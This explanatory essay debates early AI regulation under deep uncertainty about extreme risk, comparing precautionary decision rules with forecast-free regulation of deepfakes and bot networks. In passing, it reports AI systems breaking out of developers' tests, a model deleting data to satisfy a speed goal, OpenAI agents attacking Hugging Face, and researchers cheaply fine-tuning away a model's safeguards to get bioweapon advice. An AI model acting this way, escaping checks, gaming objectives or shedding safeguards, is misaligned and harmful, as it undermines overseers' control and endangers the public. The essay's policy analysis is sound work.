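# Deepfake video, bot networks and the case for early AI regulation under deep uncertainty about extreme risks

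## What the dispute is about

Governments have to decide whether to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) now or wait for more evidence. Some harms are already visible, such as faked videos of real people, networks of automated accounts, and AI systems that act against their instructions. Others, up to human extinction, have never happened, and informed people disagree about whether they ever will. The policy question is whether the visible harms justify new law today, even if a catastrophe is decades away or never comes. Some people in this debate expect one much sooner.

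A legislator in December 2026 might have a file of faked videos from the last election, a study of an automated campaign against a vaccination programme, and several accounts of AI systems that broke out of the tests their developers had set. She has no estimate of the probability of catastrophe that all her expert witnesses would accept. She has to decide whether to legislate and on what grounds, and those grounds will shape the law. A law about faked videos would bind the people who publish them and the platforms that carry them, while a law against catastrophe would mostly bind the few companies that train the most capable models.

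### The terms

A deepfake is a video, audio recording or image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. For example, a deepfake might show a candidate announcing, the evening before the vote, that she has left the race. A bot network is a large set of accounts that one operator runs with software and presents as independent people. For example, five hundred profiles, each with its own name and photograph, might all complain about the same hospital in the same week.

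With deepfakes and bot networks, the AI does what its user wants. In model misbehaviour, an AI system acts against the instructions or interests of its developer or user without any human asking it to. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, mention a system that its developers trained to sort data quickly, and the fastest method it found was to delete the data.

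An extreme risk is a possible harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control over AI systems, or extinction. An example could be a pandemic that an amateur starts with a model's help. "Existential risk" covers only permanent loss of control and extinction.

The evidence for these harms is very uneven. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, but say that systematic data on its frequency and severity are scarce. The legislator can therefore know that deepfake fraud happens, but not how common it is. Over 100 experts helped to produce the survey, which recommends no policy. It describes the use of AI for manipulation as real but not yet widespread. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Bengio, Clare and colleagues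 judge that current systems cannot yet cause a loss of control, which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way back. That judgement is based on work published before December 2025.

### How the dispute arose

The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. Extreme risks from AI became a mainstream political concern in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies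 signed it.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most capable models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it was not based on empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) treats this kind of objection as itself a problem. In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* examines whether reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act and in American state laws would reveal such incidents.

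### Risk and deep uncertainty

The chance of rolling a four with a fair die is one in six. A car insurer can't calculate a driver's chance of an accident as precisely, but it can estimate it from records of past accidents by similar drivers. Statisticians call such a set of comparable cases a reference class. The estimate may shift by about 20 per cent depending on which records the insurer uses, which is good enough for setting a premium.

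The die and the insured car are both cases of risk in the strict sense, where people can agree on a method for finding the probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay published by AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extinction from AI is far from such a case, because no earlier event resembles it closely enough. There is also no physical model to make up for the missing records. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the large ones nobody has seen, but nobody has an equivalent for technological progress and the politics around it. Under this condition, called deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree on how to estimate the probabilities, and sometimes cannot even agree on what the possible outcomes are.

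In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people skilled at predicting events such as elections and wars, tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

That gap is wide enough to change a decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule would remove a tenth of the risk and cost one-thousandth of what the catastrophe would destroy. If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, the rule is worth its cost when 0.1 × *p* is greater than 0.001, or *p* is above 1 per cent. The rule is easily worth its cost on the AI experts' median, but not on the superforecasters'. A real cost-benefit calculation would have the same structure, and there is no track record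 of extinctions to help choose between the medians.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of extinction risk from AI should not guide policy, since a liberal state should not restrict people because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) responds to them directly in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, pointing out that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities. He recommends maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that the published estimates deserve little weight. They also give reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting, and a forecaster's track record would hardly reveal a habit of overestimating the probability of rare events.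 But nobody can tell from this how much to lower the estimates, and lowering an estimate of 3 per cent would still leave some risk.

Governments can also plan without agreeing on how likely extreme risks are. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose that governments ask what they could do in many different scenarios, and worry less about which is most likely. For example, a government could ask who would notice if a model copied itself onto rented computers, and who would have the legal power to switch the machines off. As a warning, they cite Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

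### Kinds of rule

Ex ante rules are duties that apply before a developer releases a system, such as a duty to test it for dangerous capabilities. Ex post rules provide liability and remedies after harm, such as a woman's right to sue the man who made a faked video showing her face.

Deep uncertainty affects the regulation of deepfakes and extreme risks differently. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2024) argues that managing risks in advance presumes knowledge of outcomes that nobody has for generative AI. In the institute's interview with her, *Regulating AI*, she contrasts this with a new medicine, for which earlier testing gives a rough idea of the unsafe dose. Howell prefers rules for particular uses, and redress when harm occurs. That is workable for a faked video, but redress requires a victim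 who survives to claim it and a defendant who can pay, and an extreme harm might leave neither.

Rules also differ in whom they bind. A rule on uses forbids an act, such as publishing a sexual deepfake of someone without her consent. A rule on platforms might require a social network to remove that deepfake within a fixed time. A rule on developers applies to the company that trains the model, as SB 1047, an ex ante rule, did. Rules on any of these targets can apply before or after harm, so a court could also hold a developer liable afterwards. Incident reporting is harder to classify by timing, because the duty exists in advance but requires action only after something has gone wrong.

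### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the legislator's predicament the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. If she acts early, she may entrench a rule that is ineffective or harmful. If she waits for conclusive data, AI may cause harm first. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described the risk of acting early more mildly, saying that measures might turn out "ineffective or unnecessary". It also described two kinds of framework that might ease the problem. One triggers safeguards only when new evidence of risk appears, and the other requires developers to supply evidence of safety before release.

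The predicament is older than AI. David Collingridge called it the "dilemma of control" in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the book's best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. In one of his examples, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, whole economies depended on the car.

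Collingridge proposed ways to deal with his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. He wanted decision-makers to prefer choices that they could later correct, and to keep several technical options open so that society did not come to rely on one. For legislators, this advice favours laws that a later parliament can easily amend. It also counts against some things developers do, such as publishing a model's weights. These are the numbers that training produces, and once they are public, anyone can run the model and the company can never recall them.

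Regulators have done better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation. It finds that regulators did well when a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, as with air pollutants from combustion. They also did well when a few competent operators could build precaution into their equipment and routines, as in civil aviation and nuclear power. They struggled when the mechanism was new, when the harm depended on how people responded, or when the technology was diffuse and hard to define.

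By that standard, the legislator's files should not be grouped together. Deepfake fraud uses new tools, but it is impersonation, which courts have dealt with for centuries. The effect of a bot network depends on how its readers react. Loss of control would be a new mechanism, although the companies most likely to cause it are, for now, few enough to supervise. The article's optimism is also conditional, since rules that arrive late and then catch up count as a success only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

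### The argument in four premises

The case for early regulation is easier to assess as a list of claims:

1. The present harms from deepfakes, bot networks and misbehaving models are serious.
2. Rules can reduce those harms at an acceptable cost.
3. Those rules, or the institutions that enforce them, also reduce extreme risk.
4. Waiting costs more than it teaches.

If all four hold, governments should regulate now, whatever the date or the probability of a catastrophe.

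Premise 3 links the visible harms to the extreme ones, and it is shaky as a general claim. Tokson and colleagues defend it with the example of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model go wrong. Red teaming catches toxic outputs, and it also shows how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations and how much dangerous information it contains. The premise holds in that case, but a duty to label faked videos does not help a regulator find out whether a model would resist being switched off. The version about institutions is more plausible, since an agency with technical staff and the power to demand documents could use both to address either kind of harm. But that benefit comes from the agency, so a deepfake law that does not create one would not provide it.

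People who would regulate now on precautionary grounds accept all four premises, but their argument does not need the first. For Tokson, a non-trivial chance of catastrophe is enough reason to act by itself, and the present harms strengthen the case.

Those who want to regulate present harms without relying on forecasts accept that these harms are serious, that rules can reduce them, and that waiting to address them would do too much damage. Their case does not depend on the claim about extreme risk, and some of them distrust it. Relations with the precautionary camp have been poor. In 2024, Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* described "doomers" and "ethicists" as attacking each other while industry prepared to oppose both.

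Narayanan and Kapoor's position is hard to classify. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make matters worse. They prefer resilience, meaning measures that help society limit harm and recover from it. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, thinks their argument does not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. If so, someone could agree with them about catastrophe and still vote for a deepfake law.

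Opponents of new rules reject different premises. The Lawfare article quotes a technology executive who said in 2023 that "we shouldn't regulate AI until we see some meaningful harm". He was denying that the present harms were serious, which is much harder to do now that Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media. That evidence does not refute Howell's position. She grants that some harm is inevitable, but she denies that advance rules can prevent what nobody can foresee. She also rejects the claim that waiting teaches too little, because she expects society to learn from experience with the technology.

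How much governments learn by waiting depends partly on whether anyone is collecting the evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, and note that calls for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. They propose 15 regulatory goals to help governments identify and study AI risks. Legislators who took their advice could begin by requiring companies to disclose what they know, even before experts agree on how likely the risks are.

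## The case for regulating now

The American law professors Matthew Tokson, Yonathan Arbel and Albert Lin have set out the precautionary case in detail. They offer two arguments, and a legislator could accept either one alone. The first is that not knowing the probability of a catastrophe doesn't justify inaction when the catastrophe is a real possibility. The second is that much of the same regulation would address both present harms and extreme risks, so a government can act without deciding which matters more.

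### Uncertainty as an excuse

Tokson imagines scientists telling the head of a US agency that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians. In this scenario, most researchers in the field expect the technology to be dangerous, but nobody can say precisely how likely the harm is. Tokson thinks only a radical libertarian would want the agency to wait for a precise figure, and he thinks AI is in the same position. He concedes that AI is more uncertain than climate change or pandemics, and that regulation would be a mistake if officials judged that the innovation it blocked was worth more than the harm it prevented. He claims only that uncertainty is not a sufficient reason to do nothing.

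He also denies that estimates of extinction risk are arbitrary. Extinction through AI would take several steps, and each has some precedent. Developers would have to build AI that is generally more capable than people, and they have already built systems that beat people at chess and Go. The AI would have to pursue goals at odds with human interests, as some current systems do in small ways. It would then have to wipe out humans, the less capable species, and other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet. A forecaster can estimate a probability for each step and multiply the probabilities.

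Multiplying invented figures of 50, 20 and 10 per cent gives 1 per cent. If each figure could be half or double, the product could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 8 per cent. The method therefore gives little idea of the size of the risk, though it does give reasons to take the risk seriously. Tokson also cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more, well above the experts' median of 3 per cent in the 2022 tournament. The argument from uncertainty doesn't depend on either figure, because it requires only a credible danger.

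### The precautionary principle

This reasoning applies the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes part of the principle's appeal to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease. By the time they had that proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

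One much-quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference. Under it, states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread in the United States and wrote a stronger version. Under theirs, governments should take precautions, and whoever proposes a risky activity should bear the burden of proof.

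Applied to AI, the Rio version would stop a government from shelving a cheap testing rule merely because experts disagree about the risk of extinction. The Wingspread version would require a developer to show that a model was safe. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, come close to the Wingspread version when they suggest a licensing scheme that might require a company to justify a new system's safety before developing it.

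Governments and companies have often cited missing proof as a reason to do nothing, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in reply to critics who call the Rio version of the precautionary principle empty because nobody demands absolute proof before acting. Tokson replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that their liberal rule against acting on contested beliefs would strike down much of existing law. Some philosophers derive precaution from a liberal premise, the harm principle, under which a government may restrict liberty to prevent harm to others. The worse the harm, the less probable it has to be to justify the restriction.

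The Rio version is therefore hard to reject, but it doesn't specify how much precaution a government should take. To decide that, a government needs a decision rule, and Tokson and his co-authors propose maximin.

### Maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) with a choice between two gambles. In one, a person either receives $100 or is shot. In the other, he either receives $50 or gets a slap on the wrist. If he has no idea how likely each result is, he should take the second gamble under maximin, because its worst outcome, a slap, is better than being shot.

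The same reasoning works for AI policy. The figures in this table are invented, and they stand for how well society does overall.

| | AI turns out safe | AI turns out dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate now | 80 | −20 |
| Do not regulate | 100 | −1,000 |

Regulation has a payoff of −20 if AI is safe, because it slows down useful products. If AI is dangerous, regulation prevents nearly all of the damage. A legislator who follows maximin compares the worst outcome of regulating, −20, with the worst outcome of not regulating, −1,000, and regulates. She would do the same if the chance of danger were one in a billion, because maximin doesn't use probabilities.

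Expected value, the standard method, weights each outcome by its probability. If *p* is the probability that AI is dangerous, regulating is worth 80(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 80 − 100*p*. Not regulating is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 100 − 1,100*p*. Regulating is therefore the better choice when *p* is above 2 per cent. Someone who believed Tokson's figure of 10 per cent would regulate under either expected value or maximin. Maximin makes a difference only to people who think the probability is below 2 per cent or that nobody can know it.

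The table also assumes that regulation works very well. Suppose a weaker rule only softened the catastrophe from −1,000 to −900. Expected value would then favour regulation only if the probability of catastrophe were above about 17 per cent. If the rule softened it only to −980, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Maximin would still favour regulation, because −980 is better than −1,000. It would do so even if the rule wiped out all the benefits of safe AI in exchange for that small improvement.

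Maximin performs even worse when a rule usually works but sometimes fails. Suppose regulation prevents the catastrophe nine times out of ten. In the tenth case, society loses 1,000 from the catastrophe and 20 from the regulation, so the outcome is −1,020. Expected value favours regulating once *p* rises just above 2 per cent. A strict follower of maximin would still reject the rule, though it removes nine-tenths of the danger, because its worst outcome is worse than the −1,000 of a catastrophe without regulation.

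No AI law on offer would abolish the danger, which is a serious problem for the maximin argument. Phillips-Robins (2022) makes a related point about pandemics in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*. Every policy leaves some chance of the worst outcome, so maximin can't help a government choose between them. In practice, Tokson relies on a looser test, under which regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk. That test is sensible, but it isn't maximin, and it again raises the questions of how large the risk is and how much the rule reduces it.

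*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) suggests a better basis for precaution. It argues that decision-makers should give worse outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities, and that they need not consider only the worst outcome. In the table, a legislator who gave the chance of danger double weight would regulate when that chance was above 1 per cent, instead of 2 per cent. She would also accept the law that works nine times out of ten at almost the same threshold.

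### When the worst case should decide

Gardiner never proposed maximin for every decision. He adapted conditions from the philosopher John Rawls, and recommended the rule only when all four of them hold:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes.
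- The threats are realistic.

AI arguably meets most of these conditions. Experts can't agree on probabilities, extinction is unacceptable, and Tokson's precedents make the threat at least credible. But Harvard law professor Sunstein (2024) argues in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that a society which eliminated AI's worst cases would also lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The table sets those gains at only 20. If safe, unregulated AI were worth 1,000 instead of 100, expected value would favour regulation only if the worst case were more than about 48 per cent likely.

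Sunstein suspects that Gardiner's conditions make the principle trivial, because a society that can remove a danger of catastrophe by giving up almost nothing should obviously do so, and hardly needs a philosophical principle to justify it. The hard cases are those in which precaution means giving up a lot. He also notes that two older applications of this reasoning, to genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's principle does not capture people's intuitions about precaution, and that varied precautionary practices from navigation capture them better.

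Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the rule "a terrible idea" for most regulation, though attractive under certain conditions. He sees a role for it when probabilities are truly unavailable, and he would have regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by guarding against it. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Regulators following maximin would ban it, but the possible loss is too small to justify giving up the possible benefits. If the possible loss were millions of deaths, a ban could be justified. Regulators can often make this rough comparison without knowing any probabilities.

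They may also know more than they think. Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty from bounded uncertainty, in which experts can agree on a range of probabilities but not on which values within it are more likely. If they agreed only that *p* lay between 3 and 20 per cent, regulating would be the better choice under the original table throughout that range. If they agreed on a range from 0.1 to 1 per cent, waiting would be better. Maximin is worth considering only when the range is very wide or includes the threshold between the two choices.

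Arbel and colleagues anticipate the objection that regulation would sacrifice some of AI's benefits. They reply that many of those benefits come with harms, such as economic growth with mass unemployment, and that regulating a technology doesn't mean banning it. They also argue that human existence is already valuable and that people would keep innovating without super-capable AI, so preventing extinction could be worth losing even enormous gains. They add that governments could relax the rules in an emergency that only advanced AI could resolve, such as an approaching asteroid or an exceptionally lethal pandemic, and that later generations could still choose to speed up development.

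The last reply is the strongest because it doesn't depend on how large the gains are. A society that goes slowly can change its mind later, which is impossible after extinction. But delay is also irreversible for people who die of a disease that AI would have cured. The reply about emergencies is weaker, since a government that had held back research for decades might not have the AI it needed when an asteroid appeared. Arbel and colleagues answer that a marginal gain in preparedness can't justify having no regulation at all. That is right, but it supports light rules better than heavy ones.

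### Tools for officials

Officials who accept some precaution still need a way to compare policies. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) looked for a method that American agencies could use. At the time, agencies followed 2003 guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets the rules for their cost-benefit analyses. They were supposed to describe several scenarios when they couldn't quantify a risk, but Farber complains that the guidance didn't explain how to build the scenarios or how to use them.

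One of Farber's tools, α-maxmin, takes a weighted average of each policy's best and worst cases. The weight on the worst case, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how pessimistic the decision-maker wants to be. In the table, regulating scores 80 − 100α and not regulating scores 100 − 1,100α, so regulating scores higher whenever α is above 0.02. The arithmetic is the same as for expected value because the table has only two columns, but α is a value judgement rather than a forecast like *p*. Farber likes the method because elected officials have to answer three plain questions: what the best plausible case is, what the worst plausible case is, and how pessimistic to be.

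Minimax regret, a related rule that philosophers discuss, favours the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. If a decision-maker regulates and AI proves safe, her regret is 20. If she doesn't regulate and AI proves dangerous, her regret is 980, the gap between −20 and −1,000. She therefore regulates. With the feeble regulation that improves the catastrophe only to −980, her largest regret is 20 whether or not she regulates, so the rule no longer favours regulation. It therefore avoids a problem with maximin, which favours even a slight improvement in the worst case no matter how much is lost in other cases.

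Farber also recommends Robust Decision Making, a method developed by researchers at RAND, an American research institute. Analysts run a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and find the policies that do reasonably well in most of them. They then look for the conditions in which those policies fail, redesign the policies and run the model again. For AI, the assumptions might include how quickly capabilities grow and how often companies evade the rules. The results are only as good as the model, and nobody has a well-tested model of how AI might cause a catastrophe. Still, analysts could use the method to identify laws that would work only if AI progressed slowly.

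Farber admits that decision science has no agreed method for handling extreme risks whose probabilities are unknown. This equally weakens the claim that rationality requires maximin (choosing the option with the least bad worst case) and the claim that a rational government must wait until it can estimate the probabilities.

### Which objections survive

Regulation also has a worst case. Sunstein's best-known objection to strong forms of precaution is that they forbid both regulating and not regulating, because every course of action carries some risk. Phillips-Robins applies the point to AI, which might design cures for the worst diseases or might destroy humanity. If a strict law delayed a vaccine and a pandemic then did as much damage as dangerous AI would have done, both rows of the table would contain −1,000 and maximin would rank them equally.

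The usual reply to this objection, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. How well this reply works depends on the law. A few months of testing before a release might delay a useful product but would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, while a ban lasting decades might cause one. Arbel and colleagues consider attempts to build AI that improves itself or modifies its own source code particularly well suited to "precautionary regulation or prohibition", so the objection still largely applies to that part of their proposal.

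Tiny probabilities are harder to deal with. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a minute chance of creating a "strangelet", an arrangement of quarks that could collapse the Earth into a very dense sphere. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at a minimum of $600 trillion. By that estimate, spending $600 million to prevent a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be justified. A government that accepted this reasoning without limit could be made to take precautions by anyone with a story that ended in extinction. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

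Gardiner would exclude the strangelet as unrealistic. Phillips-Robins replies that any threshold of realism is implicitly a probability, and that an official who has a probability might as well use it in a cost-benefit analysis. This goes a little too far, because officials can ask whether a threat has a known mechanism, a precedent or serious scientific support without putting a number on it, and AI has better precedents than the strangelet did. But some credible threats are still very improbable, and maximin treats them the same as probable ones. The objection therefore counts heavily against maximin. It also counts against expected value, since a large enough loss can outweigh almost any improbability.

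Phillips-Robins thinks governments neglect catastrophic risks, and he wants agencies to report on them every year. He doesn't oppose regulation, but he wants agencies to use quantified cost-benefit analysis, because he regards deep uncertainty as incoherent in practical policymaking. People who say they can't put a probability on an attack on the New York subway still take the subway to work, so they must think the probability is negligible. In the same way, a legislator who votes against the rule in the table is acting as if *p* were below 2 per cent, whether or not she has thought about it.

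Sunstein answers this well. An observer could work out probabilities from how his two Labradors respond to cars and strangers, but the dogs don't know the odds. A vote shows what a legislator was prepared to bet on, and it adds nothing to the evidence about AI. Phillips-Robins still has a point about candour, because if she has to state the probability at which she would change her vote, her colleagues can at least argue with it.

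He also concedes that the numbers can be misleading. His example is climate change, where scientists give a 90 per cent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by between two and five degrees. That leaves about a 5 per cent chance of more than five degrees. If the possible temperatures follow a normal bell curve, there is little chance of more than six. If the distribution has a "fat tail", with extreme results much more common, the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1 per cent. The choice of curve can dominate the calculation, and the data may not show which curve is right. Phillips-Robins therefore wants every agency to make its case in words as well as figures. His position is fairly close to that of Farber, who was writing for the same institute, LawAI, in the same month.

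His most damaging complaint is that precaution offers little guidance beyond "Do something!" The argument from uncertainty does not answer this complaint. A legislator might be convinced that she should act and still not know whether to vote for a deepfake law, a licensing scheme or more money for safety research. The argument from overlap is partly meant to guide that choice.

### The same rules for both kinds of harm

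Arbel and colleagues want governments to regulate AI as a technology, from design and training through to release, as well as its particular uses. They cite an experiment with a language model that had cost Meta an estimated $5 million to train. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked it how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it, and it refused. They then spent about $200 on further training to remove its safeguards, and the model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues note that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. But people can also remove safeguards in the same way to commit fraud or send spam.

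In another example, OpenAI researchers were training a model to write text that people would rate highly. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people rated lowest. Raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the training had finished. Nobody came to serious harm, but Arbel and colleagues think such an error should count as a major accident. Supervising training could catch such an error whether it produced obscene text or something far more dangerous.

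Tokson and colleagues claim three links between the two kinds of harm. The most concrete is that the same legal tools can address both. A law requiring government screening before release could let a regulator block a model that makes sexual deepfakes or one that helps people make weapons. Liability for accidents encourages developers to test their products carefully in general. Rules on how AI companies are owned and run could keep them from racing to release unsafe models.

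Testing whether a model will put a real woman's face into pornography does not show whether it would help someone make a virus. A screening law would therefore reduce extreme risks only if the regulator also paid to test for them.

The second link is that early laws lay the groundwork for later ones, since legislators can meet a new threat more easily by amending an existing law than by starting again. This is plausible when the existing law binds the right people. If a statute already requires developers to test their models, a later parliament can add a test to the list. But if it only obliges social networks to remove deepfakes, extending it to the training of models would amount to writing a new law. The claim therefore supports early rules on developers much better than early rules on users and platforms. Rules on developers are also the ones opponents resist most, as the fight over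 SB 1047 showed.

Arbel and colleagues give other reasons for starting with developers. Courts are short of resources, victims often can't trace an AI harm to a particular wrongdoer, and penalties may come too late or be too small to deter anyone. Separate laws for every use would leave gaps, while general rules might cover harms nobody has thought of. These are good reasons to doubt that rules enforced after harm occurs are enough, but they don't show that a licensing office would recognise an unforeseen danger.

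The third link is political momentum. People who fear catastrophe might support the same broad AI law as people worried about privacy or deepfakes, even if neither group has thought much about the other's concern. Arbel and colleagues compare this with climate change, citing research in which people who had experienced its effects were more likely to change their minds about it. Their evidence is an analogy, and momentum could also run out, because legislators who have just passed a deepfake law may feel that they have dealt with AI. Arbel and colleagues argue more convincingly that infighting between the two camps hurts both, and they accept that separate laws on fraud or discrimination are worth having too.

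### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions the assumption made so far that present harms and extreme risks are separate problems that happen to need similar laws. She calls the usual picture of extreme risk the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a very powerful AI causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under her alternative, the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact over time, weakening the institutions that normally absorb shocks. Eventually a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next, and civilisation collapses beyond recovery.

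Suppose that deepfakes lead people to distrust genuine recordings, bot networks make them believe that their neighbours hold extreme views, and faulty AI systems make hospitals and banks less reliable. Then a pandemic arrives that a society in better condition would have coped with. The government broadcasts instructions, but many people think the video is fake, and the hospitals are already struggling.

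If Kasirzadeh is right, a law against deepfakes reduces existential risk directly, even if it creates no agency and requires no model testing. Visible and extreme harms would then be linked even where the argument about shared tools fails. People who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction would also have much less to disagree about, since both would be describing the same process at different stages.

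The hypothesis describes how this could happen, but there is much less evidence that it is happening. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so legislators can't tell whether their country is close to one. Societies have also recovered from wars, depressions and long periods of distrust, so the hypothesis needs a reason why the damage from AI would be permanent. Without one, almost anything that erodes trust could count as a step towards collapse. Researchers could test parts of the hypothesis, for example by measuring whether exposure to deepfakes makes people ignore genuine emergency broadcasts. Until they find such effects, legislators have to justify a deepfake law mainly by the fraud and abuse it prevents.

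## The case for regulating present harms without forecasts of catastrophe

Many people think fraud and abuse are reason enough to regulate AI, and would rather leave extinction out of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor would leave it out because they think no forecast of catastrophe is good enough to justify restricting anyone's freedom. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, would do so because they think talk of extinction distracts from the people AI has already hurt.

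Gebru, Bender and two co-authors published a statement in March 2023 in reply to the open letter that asked for a six-month pause. They objected that the letter ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and filling the internet with synthetic media. Because they hold developers responsible for these harms, they want laws now that would let people know when they are looking at synthetic media and would make companies document their training data and models.

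Narayanan and Kapoor are warier of rules on developers, though they support some transparency requirements. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. If AI is like that, they argue, the risks that matter most are entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance, a weaker free press and job losses in particular occupations. These risks overlap with the accumulating disruptions Kasirzadeh describes, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the result would be existential. Some critics of the industry reject even the label "normal", as Watters (2026) did in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series on AI in education.

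### Why they distrust the numbers

In their essay AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor find neither comparable past events nor a reliable theory behind forecasts of extinction from AI. They hold these forecasts to the same standard as a claim that aliens have an 80 per cent chance of landing within ten years, which nobody would act on without asking for evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can forecast some events that have never happened before. A Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that it resembled other failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. For extinction through AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They think none of these comparisons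 helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

Theory doesn't help much either. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the number of computations in a human brain. That number is a guess, and even a correct one would not show whether people could control the AI.

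Forecasters must therefore rely on judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, the median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Members of each group also disagreed widely with one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance at 0.25 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 12 per cent or more. Three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1 per cent or less, and the lowest quarter gave estimates close to zero.

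The 2 per cent threshold in the precautionary payoff table falls between the two medians, so a legislator's vote could depend on which group she believed. Even picking a group wouldn't entirely settle how to vote, because at least a quarter of the AI experts also gave forecasts below the threshold.

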